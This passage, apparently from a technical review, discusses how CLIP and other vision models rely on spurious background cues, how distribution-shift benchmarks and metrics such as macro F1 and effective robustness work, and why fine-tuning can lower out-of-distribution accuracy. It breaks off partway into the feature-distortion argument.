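Larger models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the larger ViT-bigG/14. Training on more data of the same kind, LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Filtering the data helped more, since ViT-L/14 had a smaller drop when trained on DataComp-1B than on LAION-2B. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger collection contains the same correlations as a smaller one, which would explain why more data alone does little.

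Supervised models lose less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP models that do similarly well on the easy ones. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the supervised ViT-B/16 both recognise about 85 percent of the easy photographs, but on the hard ones the CLIP model loses 15 points and the supervised model 10. The gap is only 1.7 points when the CLIP model is trained on filtered data: the DataComp model loses 9.4 points, and the supervised ConvNeXt-L, which is equally accurate on the easy photographs, loses 7.7.

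### A linear model of the shortcut

Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that the contrastive loss does not protect against spurious cues. Their task has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has a core feature with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and a background feature with mean $\mu_s a$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, where $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Thus $p$ measures how reliably the background matches the class. Both the image and its caption come from these two features. The encoders are linear, and the loss is a simplified contrastive loss without exponentials.

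The theorem concerns a large training set with $p$ close to 1. If one abbreviates $w_c = 1+\sigma_c^2$ and $w_s = 2\mu_s p - 1$, the error on test images whose background disagrees with their class is, apart from a vanishing term, at least

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c-w_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2\sigma_c^2+w_s^2\sigma_s^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two abbreviations act like the weights that the trained model gives to the core feature and to the background. For example, let $\sigma_c = 1$, $\sigma_s = 0.5$, $\mu_s = 2$ and $p \approx 1$. The core feature then has weight 2 and the background weight 3. The model gets at least 65 percent of the images with a disagreeing background wrong, although it classifies about 98 percent of those with an agreeing background correctly.

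The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It requires $\mu_s \ge (\sigma_c^2+2)/2$, which means that the background outweighs the core feature when $p$ is 1. It also assumes that captions carry the background feature, whereas real captions usually leave the background out. The theorem therefore shows that contrastive training can produce a strong shortcut, but it doesn't estimate how strong the shortcut is in CLIP.

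An experiment with artificial colours supports the more modest claim that the contrastive loss does not help. The training images showed nine classes of object. Each class had its own background colour, which appeared in 80 percent of its images, and the test images broke this link. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with its contrastive loss, once with captions that named only the object and once with captions that also named the background colour. Neither version was noticeably more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder. The second result is more surprising, because captions that name the background ought to make it easier to tell object and colour apart.

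### Errors by the location of the evidence

A drop in accuracy between two groups of photographs could have several causes. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tried to find the cause of each error by locating the part of the image that raised its affinity with the wrong class.

Their method, cluster-based concept importance, starts from the vectors that CLIP's image encoder computes for the patches. It sorts these vectors into a few clusters (seven in their examples), so that patches of water tend to end up in one cluster and patches of bird in another. It then hides one cluster at a time by setting the attention to its patches to zero in every layer. The rest of the image stays as it was, and no black or grey patches enter the picture. If $s$ is the original affinity with the predicted class and $s_k$ the affinity with cluster $k$ hidden, the importance of the cluster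 is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j}(s-s_j)}.$$

The values $w_k$ form a heat map over the image. A segmentation model, GroundedSAM, outlines the foreground objects, and an error counts as foreground-driven or background-driven according to how the heat map overlaps with the foreground and background. For foreground-driven errors, OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o labels whether the predicted and true classes look alike, based on their names.

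The heat maps identify pixels that affect accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet pictures with noise, accuracy fell faster than when they used rankings from any other method they tried. The segmentation looks reliable, since its average overlap with existing annotations is 0.93.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23 percent of the errors in the easy group and 7.26 percent in the hard group. These must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because the matching figure for confusion between look-alikes, 60.4 percent, exceeds the total error rate. Background-driven errors in this sense therefore occurred on 2.0 percent of the easy photographs and 3.4 percent of the hard ones, which explains 1.4 points of the 14.5-point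 gap between the groups' error rates.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of background reliance. For example, the easy photographs of flamingos show them in water and the hard ones show them against the sky, and the paper suggests that the change of pose may explain the errors. It is right that the easy and hard photographs can differ in more than background. But the small share of errors attributed to the background is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method can miss errors that the background causes.

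Suppose that a jaguar stands on open grass, and that its affinities with two class texts break down as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Contribution to the affinity | *jaguar* | *cheetah* |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Grass | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Suppose CLIP labels a jaguar as *cheetah* but would have answered *jaguar* on a neutral background. The heat map for *cheetah* puts 90 percent of the importance on the animal, and GPT-4o would describe the two cats as similar, so the error counts as confusion between similar classes even though the background caused it. The method measures what contributes to the affinity with one class, but the prediction depends on the difference between the affinities with the two classes, where most of the animal's contribution cancels.

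The background can also cause a gap by helping CLIP in the easy group and being absent from the hard group. The water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams, is easy for CLIP to recognize in water and hard on the ground. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph in which CLIP names the bird correctly by relying on the water. If CLIP can't recognize the bird without the water, it will get the bird wrong on the ground, and the heat map will lie on the bird. These errors won't count as background-driven, even though the water caused the gap.

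### Replacing the background

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing only the background. To build their COVAR benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, from a savanna to a living room. CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

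This is hard to reconcile with the view that backgrounds matter little, although the heat maps again explain only part of the drop in accuracy. CLIP was right on 52.2 percent of the edited pictures, and 15.6 percent of its errors were background-driven, or 7.5 percent of all edited pictures. Even if the originals contained no such errors, that would explain less than a third of the drop. The rest must come from errors attributed to the object in the heat maps, from flaws in the edited pictures, or from both.

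The editing could have considerable flaws. Emu2 was instructed to change only the background, but a generative model can also smooth or redraw the edge and texture of a small animal, which would make a slug or a lizard harder to recognise in any setting. The new lighting may not match the object, and a great white shark in a living room is unlike anything in CLIP's training data. Editing the pictures in the same way but putting each object in a *typical* setting would show how much this matters. COVAR contains some pictures of this kind, such as zebras on a savanna, but the average of 23.78 points combines them with all the others. Different CLIP models tend to do badly on the same classes, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the classes themselves, but the same pattern would appear if Emu2 damaged some classes more than others.

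Waterbirds has a control that COVAR lacks, because its birds are pasted onto both matching and mismatched backgrounds. Ranasinghe and colleagues still found a clear gap between the two for OpenAI's CLIP, so the background has a substantial effect even without Emu2.

COVAR also shows that background cues account for a larger share of errors when the object is smaller. When Agarwal and colleagues left the object unchanged but extended the scene around it, so that the object took up less of the picture, the same CLIP model's accuracy fell to 25.0 percent, and the background-driven share of its errors rose from 15.6 to 33.9 percent. In one picture, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but it labelled the picture *freight car* when the elephant was smaller. CounterAnimal leaves out photographs in which the animal is small, so it probably understates how much backgrounds matter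 when the object is far away.

The two benchmarks give different results for larger models. For the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop on CounterAnimal shrinks from 16.0 points for ViT-L/14 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. On COVAR's pictures with new backgrounds, background-driven errors stay at 6.8 percent of all pictures for both models. A larger model may be better at recognising difficult animals, which would reduce the drop on CounterAnimal without making the model less dependent on backgrounds.

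### Removing the background

Another way to test whether backgrounds cause the gap between CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups is to remove the background from both. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) divided each photograph into objects with a segmentation model, placed each object on plain grey, cropped the picture around it, and gave the result to CLIP. If backgrounds cause the whole gap, it should disappear. This test also covers the water ouzel, because it removes the helpful water from the easy photographs.

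The gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, another filtered collection. No model's gap fell below 5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds contribute to the gap but may not be its main cause, and that other factors may make the hard photographs some 8 to 10 points harder.

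Rubinstein and colleagues discuss a weakness in this procedure. Each photograph yields several cut-outs, and they used the one for which CLIP's probability of the correct class was highest. Because this selection relies on the correct label, it could favor a telling piece of background over the animal. They checked 100 pictures from Waterbirds and found this in only five. On CounterAnimal, selecting the cut-out without the correct label left a gap of 8.8 points instead of 8.5, so the selection method matters little for this model.

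Cropping is a more serious complication because it enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings. If the animals in the hard group were smaller on average, cropping would narrow the gap even for a model that ignored backgrounds. The 6.5-point narrowing for OpenAI's model is therefore a rough estimate of how much of the gap the background causes. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline of the object as an extra input, and the gap narrowed only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is less informative about the photographs because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

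The results fit together reasonably well if the gap on CounterAnimal has two parts. One part, perhaps 6 to 10 points, comes from pose, clutter and other difficulties, and makes up nearly all of the gap for models trained on filtered data. The other part comes from the background and makes up a little under half of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The better supervised models also lose 8 to 10 points, which is consistent with this explanation, though some of their loss may come from backgrounds.

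### CLIP compared with supervised models

On CounterAnimal, CLIP appears to rely on backgrounds more than supervised models do. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, had found the opposite with a different set of photographs. They used the spurious features from the extended Salient ImageNet. Each feature corresponds to one unit $i$ of a trained ResNet-50, and $r_i(x)$ is how strongly the unit responds to image $x$. For a class $c$ with a set $S(c)$ of spurious features, the *spuriosity* of an image is

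$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response over the class. An otter in rippling water scores high, and an otter on land scores low. The *spurious gap* of a model is its accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring ones.

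All 89 models in the study were less accurate on low-scoring images than on high-scoring ones, by 10 to 30 points. Models that were more accurate on high-scoring images were also more accurate on low-scoring ones, and most fell close to a straight line when the two accuracies were plotted against each other. Zero-shot CLIP lay above the line, so it did better on images without the usual cues than its accuracy on high-scoring images would predict (a form of effective robustness). Wang, Moayeri and colleagues list CLIP as the most biased model in their introduction, but this conflicts with their results section, where they call it exceptionally robust.

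The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of cues. The spurious features in *Spuriosity Rankings* come from a network trained on ImageNet, and nearly all the supervised models were trained on the same images. CounterAnimal uses backgrounds on which a CLIP model trained on web data fails. Each test is hardest on the kind of model that supplied its cues. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues provide evidence that cues depend on the training data. The size of the spurious gap varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and the gaps of any two models had an average correlation of 0.69 across classes. The supervised models have a further advantage on CounterAnimal because they were trained on labelled photographs of the same 45 animals.

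Tests that add noise to the pictures do not settle the question. Singla and colleagues measured low relative core sensitivity for CLIP, which suggests that it relies more on non-core regions than supervised models do. For loggerhead turtles, however, CLIP's ViT-B/32 lost 54 points when noise was added to the background, compared with 31 for a supervised ViT-B/32 and 74 for a supervised ResNet-50. For co-occurring objects, Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of CLIP with linear classifiers favoured CLIP. Together, these results do not show that CLIP generally relies on shortcuts either more or less than supervised models. It relies on somewhat different ones, and a comparison is fair only if neither kind of model was used to choose the cues in the test.

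### Current generative models

Vision-language models that write text have the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal with 20 class names to choose from. The models' accuracy was only 8 and 10 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, but they recognised fewer than half of the easy ones. As a share of accuracy on the easy photographs, the drops were 17 and 25 percent, compared with 18 percent for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

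Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, studied 40 open generative models with questions of the form "is there a [object]?". They used a photo collection to find which objects tend to appear together. To measure how much a model relies on the scene, they erased an object from a photograph, left its usual companions in place, and asked whether the object was there. A model that relies on the scene will tend to say yes. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. A model's *reliance* is its error on the first question minus its error on the control. Any flaw in the edited picture affects both questions, so this design largely avoids the difficulty with COVAR. They measured reliance on text similarly, by pasting in a sentence that denied the object was there and comparing the results with those for a sentence that confirmed it.

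Reliance measured on edited pictures predicted failures on real ones. Models that relied more on the scene more often reported absent objects in unedited photographs, even after Mohammad and Younis controlled for a general tendency to answer yes. They also measured reliance on text by pasting a single word into pictures. For nine models not used to design this measure, the ranking it gave closely matched their ranking by how often handwritten stickers on real objects misled them (rank correlation 0.93). Reliance on text showed no clear correlation with reliance on the scene (rank correlation −0.34, confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20), so a model that ignores misleading text may still be misled by the scene.

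Mohammad and Younis then predict the error of model $f$ on new data $Q$ as

$$\hat{E}_f(Q)=E_f+\sum_j R_{fj}\,d_j,$$

where $E_f$ is the error on ordinary questions, $R_{fj}$ is the reliance on cue $j$, and $d_j$ is the proportion of questions in $Q$ on which that cue misleads. In test sets that ask about random objects, the scene misleads on about 2 percent of questions. In some of the sets they built to be difficult, it misleads on 80 percent. A model with a reliance of 0.30 would lose 0.6 points to the scene in the former and 24 points in the latter.

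They also used the formula to choose between models without running them on the new data, and they fixed their predictions in advance. On new photographs from Objects365 and OpenImages, where the scene was misleading for 80 percent of questions, the chosen models had an average error of 18.8 percent, compared with 30.4 percent when models were chosen by their error on ordinary questions. Contrary to their prediction, the method brought no such improvement on COCO. The questions concern only whether an object is present, so the measured reliance on the scene may not carry over to choosing among a thousand classes.

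## The test sets and scores used to judge robust fine-tuning

Waterbirds and CounterAnimal test whether models rely on background cues. Research on robust fine-tuning mostly uses broader tests, in which many aspects of the images change at once. Li and colleagues tested dual risk minimization on five of these broader benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning images | OOD test images | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
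| ImageNet | Photographs of 1,000 classes | Five variants: V2, R, A, Sketch and ObjectNet | Average of five accuracies |
| iWildCam | Pictures from 243 camera traps | Pictures from 48 other camera traps | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from before 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 onwards | Accuracy in the worst region |
| Dollar Street-DA | Photographs from North America and Europe | Photographs from other continents | Accuracy |
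| GeoYFCC-DA | Photographs from one set of countries | Photographs from other countries | Accuracy |

The ID score is ordinary accuracy, except on iWildCam, where it is macro F1.

### ImageNet and its variants

The five ImageNet variants each depart from the original in a different way. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes ImageNet-V2 as a natural re-sampling of the original test set, ImageNet-R as paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch as hand-drawn sketches of all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that its makers kept because a standard network misclassified them. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and in unexpected rooms.

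Li and colleagues give the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on each variant, before and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 71.2 | +9.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 66.1 | −11.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 37.8 | −12.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.1 | −2.2 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 53.3 | −2.1 |
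| Average of the five variants | 58.7 | 54.9 | −3.8 |

Papers usually report only the average, which hides large differences between the test sets. Fine-tuning helped almost as much on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet itself, but it made performance much worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. A method could raise the average by several points just by doing better on those last two.

The rows are also hard to compare with each other. Zero-shot CLIP does better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, probably because it chooses from 200 classes instead of 1,000. ImageNet-A has the same bias as CounterAnimal, since its makers selected the photographs based on one kind of model's errors. Comparing two models on the same variant avoids the difference in class count but not the selection bias.

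### Camera traps and macro F1

The iWildCam pictures come from motion-activated cameras in several countries. Koh and colleagues randomly divided the 323 cameras, which took 203,029 pictures, so that the OOD test set contains only pictures from cameras not used in training. The ID test set contains pictures from the training cameras, taken on different days from the training pictures. Of the 182 classes, *empty* accounts for about 35 percent of the pictures.

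With so many empty pictures, a model can reach a respectable accuracy while missing every rare species, and the rare species are often the ones that conservationists most need to count. Koh and colleagues therefore use macro F1. For each class $k$, let $TP_k$ be the number of pictures that the model correctly assigns to the class, $FP_k$ the number that it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN_k$ the number of pictures of the class that it misses. Then

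$$F1_k=\frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k+FP_k+FN_k},\qquad \text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F1_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes in the test set. Every class has the same weight, however few pictures it has.

Suppose a test set has 80 empty pictures, 15 pictures of impalas and 5 of ocelots. Two models both recognise every impala. Model A never predicts *ocelot* and labels all five ocelots *empty*. Model B labels four of the five ocelots correctly and the fifth *empty*, but it also labels eight empty pictures *ocelot*.

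| | Accuracy | F1, empty | F1, impala | F1, ocelot | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 91% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

Model A makes five errors and model B makes nine, so A has the higher accuracy. But B has a much higher macro F1 because it correctly identifies some ocelots, while A identifies none.

Accuracy and macro F1 also give different results on real models. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training method, treating each camera as a group. On new cameras, Group DRO had an accuracy of 72.7 percent against 71.6 for ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between training runs, but its macro F1 was lower, at 23.9 against 31.0.

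Macro F1 is imprecise. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that many iWildCam classes have ten or fewer test pictures, too few for a good estimate of how a model does on them. If a species has only one test picture, that picture can move the whole score by more than half a point. The labels also contain errors, because some annotators labelled a whole burst of pictures at once, including frames that the animal had already left. Li and colleagues repeat each experiment five times and give confidence intervals, but these cover only the randomness of training, not how much the score would change with a different set of 48 cameras.

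The gap between the ID and OOD scores also needs careful interpretation, because the two test sets contain different species and macro F1 averages over whichever species are present. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 provides a rough check, since it has not been fine-tuned on any of the cameras. It scored 8.7 on the ID test set and 11.0 on the OOD test set, so the OOD images were slightly easier for it.

### Satellite images and the worst region

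In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Koh and colleagues train on 76,863 images from before 2013 and test on 22,108 images of other locations from 2016 onwards. They compute accuracy separately for Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and the lowest of the five is the main OOD score.

On the later images, the baseline model's accuracy was always lowest in Africa, at 32.3 percent, compared with between 55 and 60 percent in the other four regions. Its worst-region score is therefore, in effect, its accuracy on recent images of Africa. On images from before 2013, the same model had reached 69.1 percent in Africa, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas.

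Replacing half the training images with newer ones raised the worst-region accuracy from 32.3 to 48.6 percent, so the recent African images are not simply too hard to classify. They show far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from other regions, and this different mix of land uses may explain part of the drop. Lack of training data is a less convincing explanation, because Oceania has even fewer training images and the highest accuracy.

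Li and colleagues report average accuracy as the ID score and worst-region accuracy as the OOD score, so the gap between the two exaggerates the effect of time. In Koh and colleagues' baseline, average accuracy fell by only 6.7 points, from 59.7 to 53.0 percent.

### New countries

Dollar Street-DA, a collection of pictures of household objects, and GeoYFCC-DA test whether a model works in countries that supplied no training images. Li and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 64.0 percent on Dollar Street-DA in the training countries and 53.7 percent elsewhere, a gap of 10.3 points. Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss raised both scores by about 18 points, to 82.4 and 71.8 percent, but barely changed the gap, which was then 10.6 points. On GeoYFCC-DA, the gap grew from 3.9 to 13.0 points.

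These two datasets have no separate validation set, so Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images and used them both to choose settings and to compute the ID score. This probably makes the ID scores of fine-tuned models a little too high, but it does not inflate the OOD scores.

### Keeping an ability or gaining one

The benchmarks also differ in how well the original model already performs on them. The next table includes a *linear probe*, which trains only a new classification layer and leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged. Each cell gives the ID score and then the OOD score that Li and colleagues report for CLIP ViT-B/16.

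| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 / 58.7 | 79.9 / 57.2 | 81.3 / 54.9 |
| iWildCam | 8.7 / 11.0 | 44.5 / 31.1 | 48.1 / 35.0 |
| FMoW | 20.4 / 18.7 | 48.2 / 30.5 | 68.5 / 39.2 |

On the ImageNet variants, zero-shot CLIP scores higher on average than either trained model, so a robust method has zero-shot accuracy to preserve. On iWildCam and FMoW, zero-shot CLIP has little accuracy to lose, and full fine-tuning triples the OOD score on iWildCam and doubles it on FMoW. These two datasets are therefore more useful for comparing how much of the newly learned ability carries over to new cameras (iWildCam) or later years (FMoW).

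CLIP's original image features already contain useful information about camera-trap pictures. A linear probe on these features scores 31.1 on new cameras, only 3.9 points less than full fine-tuning. CLIP mainly lacked a good connection between the features and the class names. A method that preserves the original features may therefore help even where zero-shot accuracy is very low.

### Effective robustness

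OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, so a model may do well on shifted data just because it is a better classifier in general. *Effective robustness* is the part of the OOD accuracy that the ID accuracy does not explain. To measure it, researchers first plot the two accuracies of many ordinary models against each other. The points often lie close to a straight line once both accuracies $a$ have been transformed with the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$:

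$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{OOD}})\approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}})+b.$$

This probit transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where further gains are hard. The slope $m$ and the intercept $b$ come from the fitted line. The effective robustness of a model is then

$$a_{\text{OOD}}-\Phi\big(m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}})+b\big),$$

its height above the line in percentage points.

For example, let $m=1$ and $b=-0.5$. For a model with 70 percent ID accuracy, the line predicts 51 percent OOD accuracy, so a zero-shot model with 70 percent ID and 60 percent OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 9 points. Suppose that fine-tuning raises these accuracies to 80 and 62 percent. The line now predicts 63.4 percent, so effective robustness drops to −1.4 points, although the model is more accurate on both kinds of data. Someone using the model on shifted data should still prefer the fine-tuned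 version. Effective robustness is therefore a poor target to optimise, although it helps explain where OOD accuracy comes from.

Effective robustness also does not show which cues a model uses. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) measures it for one visual factor at a time. The paper compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions on ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet validation set with labels for factors such as pose, size and background. The CLIP models were above the other models' trend on six of ten factors, including shape, texture and colour, but below it on pose and partly visible objects. On background, they followed the same trend as the other models. CLIP's high effective robustness on the ImageNet variants is therefore weak evidence that it handles unusual backgrounds better.

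### When ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions

*Accuracy on the Line* reported the near-linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy on many datasets, and later researchers took it as a reason to focus on ID accuracy. One explanation for the relation is that the shifts in most benchmarks are mild. Similar pictures occur in both test sets, and a weaker model seldom gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. The relation is not guaranteed to hold, as the example of the ski resorts and shops shows.

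Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found the inverse relation in practice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their main dataset was Camelyon17, in which a model must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. In some cases both accuracies rose at first, then OOD accuracy fell while ID accuracy kept rising.

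They also showed how researchers can miss the effect. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation disappeared. The models formed a vertical band, with almost the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracies, which matches what an earlier large study had reported.

Four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, showed inverse relations to varying degrees. Teney and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that has both stable and spurious features. Adding one more spurious feature lowers the ID error, because the feature is informative on ID data, but raises the OOD error if the feature's relation to the label has changed enough.

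Their networks were not fine-tuned CLIP models, and they say it is difficult to estimate how often the effect occurs. It does occur in the ImageNet results above, where full fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by 13 points and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by nearly 12. It can also depend on the test set, since accuracy on V2 rose in the same experiment.

### Choosing hyperparameters

Li and colleagues used performance on ID validation data to choose their hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and the weight of the worst-case term. They justify this by assuming that models that do better on ID data usually do better on OOD data too. Teney and colleagues dispute that assumption.

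A better justification is that the OOD test set stands for conditions the user cannot sample in advance. Researchers who try several settings and report the one that scores best on this set have used information a real user would not have. The reported score also benefits from luck. Suppose five settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as the iWildCam baseline does between runs. The highest of the five scores will then be about 1.5 points above the settings' true level on average. That is enough to create an apparent improvement, especially for a new method with an additional setting to tune.

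Teney and colleagues are right that selecting models on ID data can discard those with the best OOD performance. Results from ID selection are a fair estimate of what a user with only ID data would get, but not of the best a method can do. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues use a separate OOD validation set, with cameras or years absent from both the training and test sets. With ordinary training, this raised the OOD score from 29.8 to 31.0 on iWildCam and from 31.9 to 32.8 on FMoW, compared with selection on ID data. On Camelyon17 it raised OOD accuracy from 65.8 to 70.3 percent, while ID accuracy fell from 98.7 to 93.2 percent. The compromise is legitimate if the user has labelled data from additional domains. But two methods are comparable only if both used the same selection rule, and a one-point lead on iWildCam could come entirely from a difference in that rule.

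### Several shifts at once

A better OOD score on these benchmarks does not prove that a model relies less on spurious cues. New camera traps differ from the old ones in lighting, colour, camera angle and the frequency of each species, as well as in background and vegetation. Koh and colleagues think models probably learn to expect particular animals at particular locations, which may explain the lower scores on new cameras. This is plausible, but they did not isolate this effect from the others. A method could gain several points by classifying dark pictures more accurately, or by recognising more of the rare species, while relying on the background as much as before.

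The other benchmarks also mix several changes. FMoW combines new construction with regional differences in land use. New satellite sensors could also have an effect, although Koh and colleagues found no sharp change in accuracy when one came into service in 2014. Sketches often lack colour, texture and background all at once, so a higher score on ImageNet-Sketch could come from better use of any remaining feature. Showing that a method reduces reliance on backgrounds would require testing the fine-tuned models on pictures in which only the background changes.

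### Test pictures that resemble the pre-training data

The ImageNet variants are out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but they may not be out-of-distribution relative to CLIP's pre-training data. The 400 million web images in that data almost certainly include many paintings, cartoons and sketches with captions that name their subjects. Some of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch may therefore come from having seen similar pictures during pre-training. CLIP's training images have not been released, so outsiders cannot check this directly.

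Comparisons between CLIP models suggest that the kind of pre-training data matters. Tu and colleagues found that models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs followed the same trend on each visual factor, while models trained on OpenAI's collection followed a different one. The LAION models were more robust to changes of shape, and the OpenAI models to changes of background and pose. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly concluded that CLIP's robustness depends on the distribution of its training data, not its quantity. Neither result shows how much of the accuracy on sketches comes from sketches in the pre-training data.

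For robust fine-tuning, the overlap favours methods that stay close to the original model. If CLIP learned to recognise drawings in pre-training, a method can do well on ImageNet-R by preserving that ability, without getting better at handling unfamiliar pictures. On iWildCam, copying the original model's predictions would give a score of only 11.0 on new cameras, so to do well a method has to learn something from the fine-tuning data that also works on those cameras.

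## Why fine-tuning lowers accuracy under distribution shift

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that fully fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet raised its ID accuracy from 68.3 to 81.4 percent but lowered its average accuracy over the five shifted variants from 58.7 to 54.8 percent. Newer methods have not eliminated this loss of accuracy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that every method it tested that updated the whole model did worse than zero-shot CLIP on datasets very unlike the fine-tuning data.

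The two main explanations are that fine-tuning damages useful features CLIP already had, and that it leads the model to rely on cues that hold only in the training data. Both can happen at once, but a remedy for one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

### Feature distortion

People often fine-tune an encoder by adding a classification layer with random weights and training both together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that starting from a random layer lowers accuracy under distribution shift. The layer's first predictions are mostly wrong, so large gradients flow back into the encoder and change its features, mainly for images like those in the training set. The trained layer then fits these changed features but not the features of other images, which have changed less. Kumar and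 colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

They prove that it happens in a two-layer linear network, which predicts a number $\hat y = v^\top Bx$ from an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates. The matrix $B$ plays the part of the encoder and computes $k$ features, and the vector $v$ plays the part of the classification layer. The correct answer is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$ for every input, shifted or not, and pre-training has supplied a matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct answers, the squared training error has the gradient

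$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so training never changes $Bu$. The term in brackets is the current error, which is large when $v$ is poor.

An invented example shows the consequence. Each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The model computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and its classification layer multiplies that feature by a single number $v$. Pre-training has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which is ideal because doubling the feature gives the correct answer for every input. Fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$, and $x_2$ is 0 in all the training data.

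| | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | | 2 | 2 |
| Only $v$ trained | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything trained | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

When all the weights are trained together in very small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ both change until their product is 2. The weight $b_2$ stays at 1 because no training input involves it. The network is then right on all the training data but wrong on the input (0, 1), although its original feature was perfect.

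The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error on shifted data:

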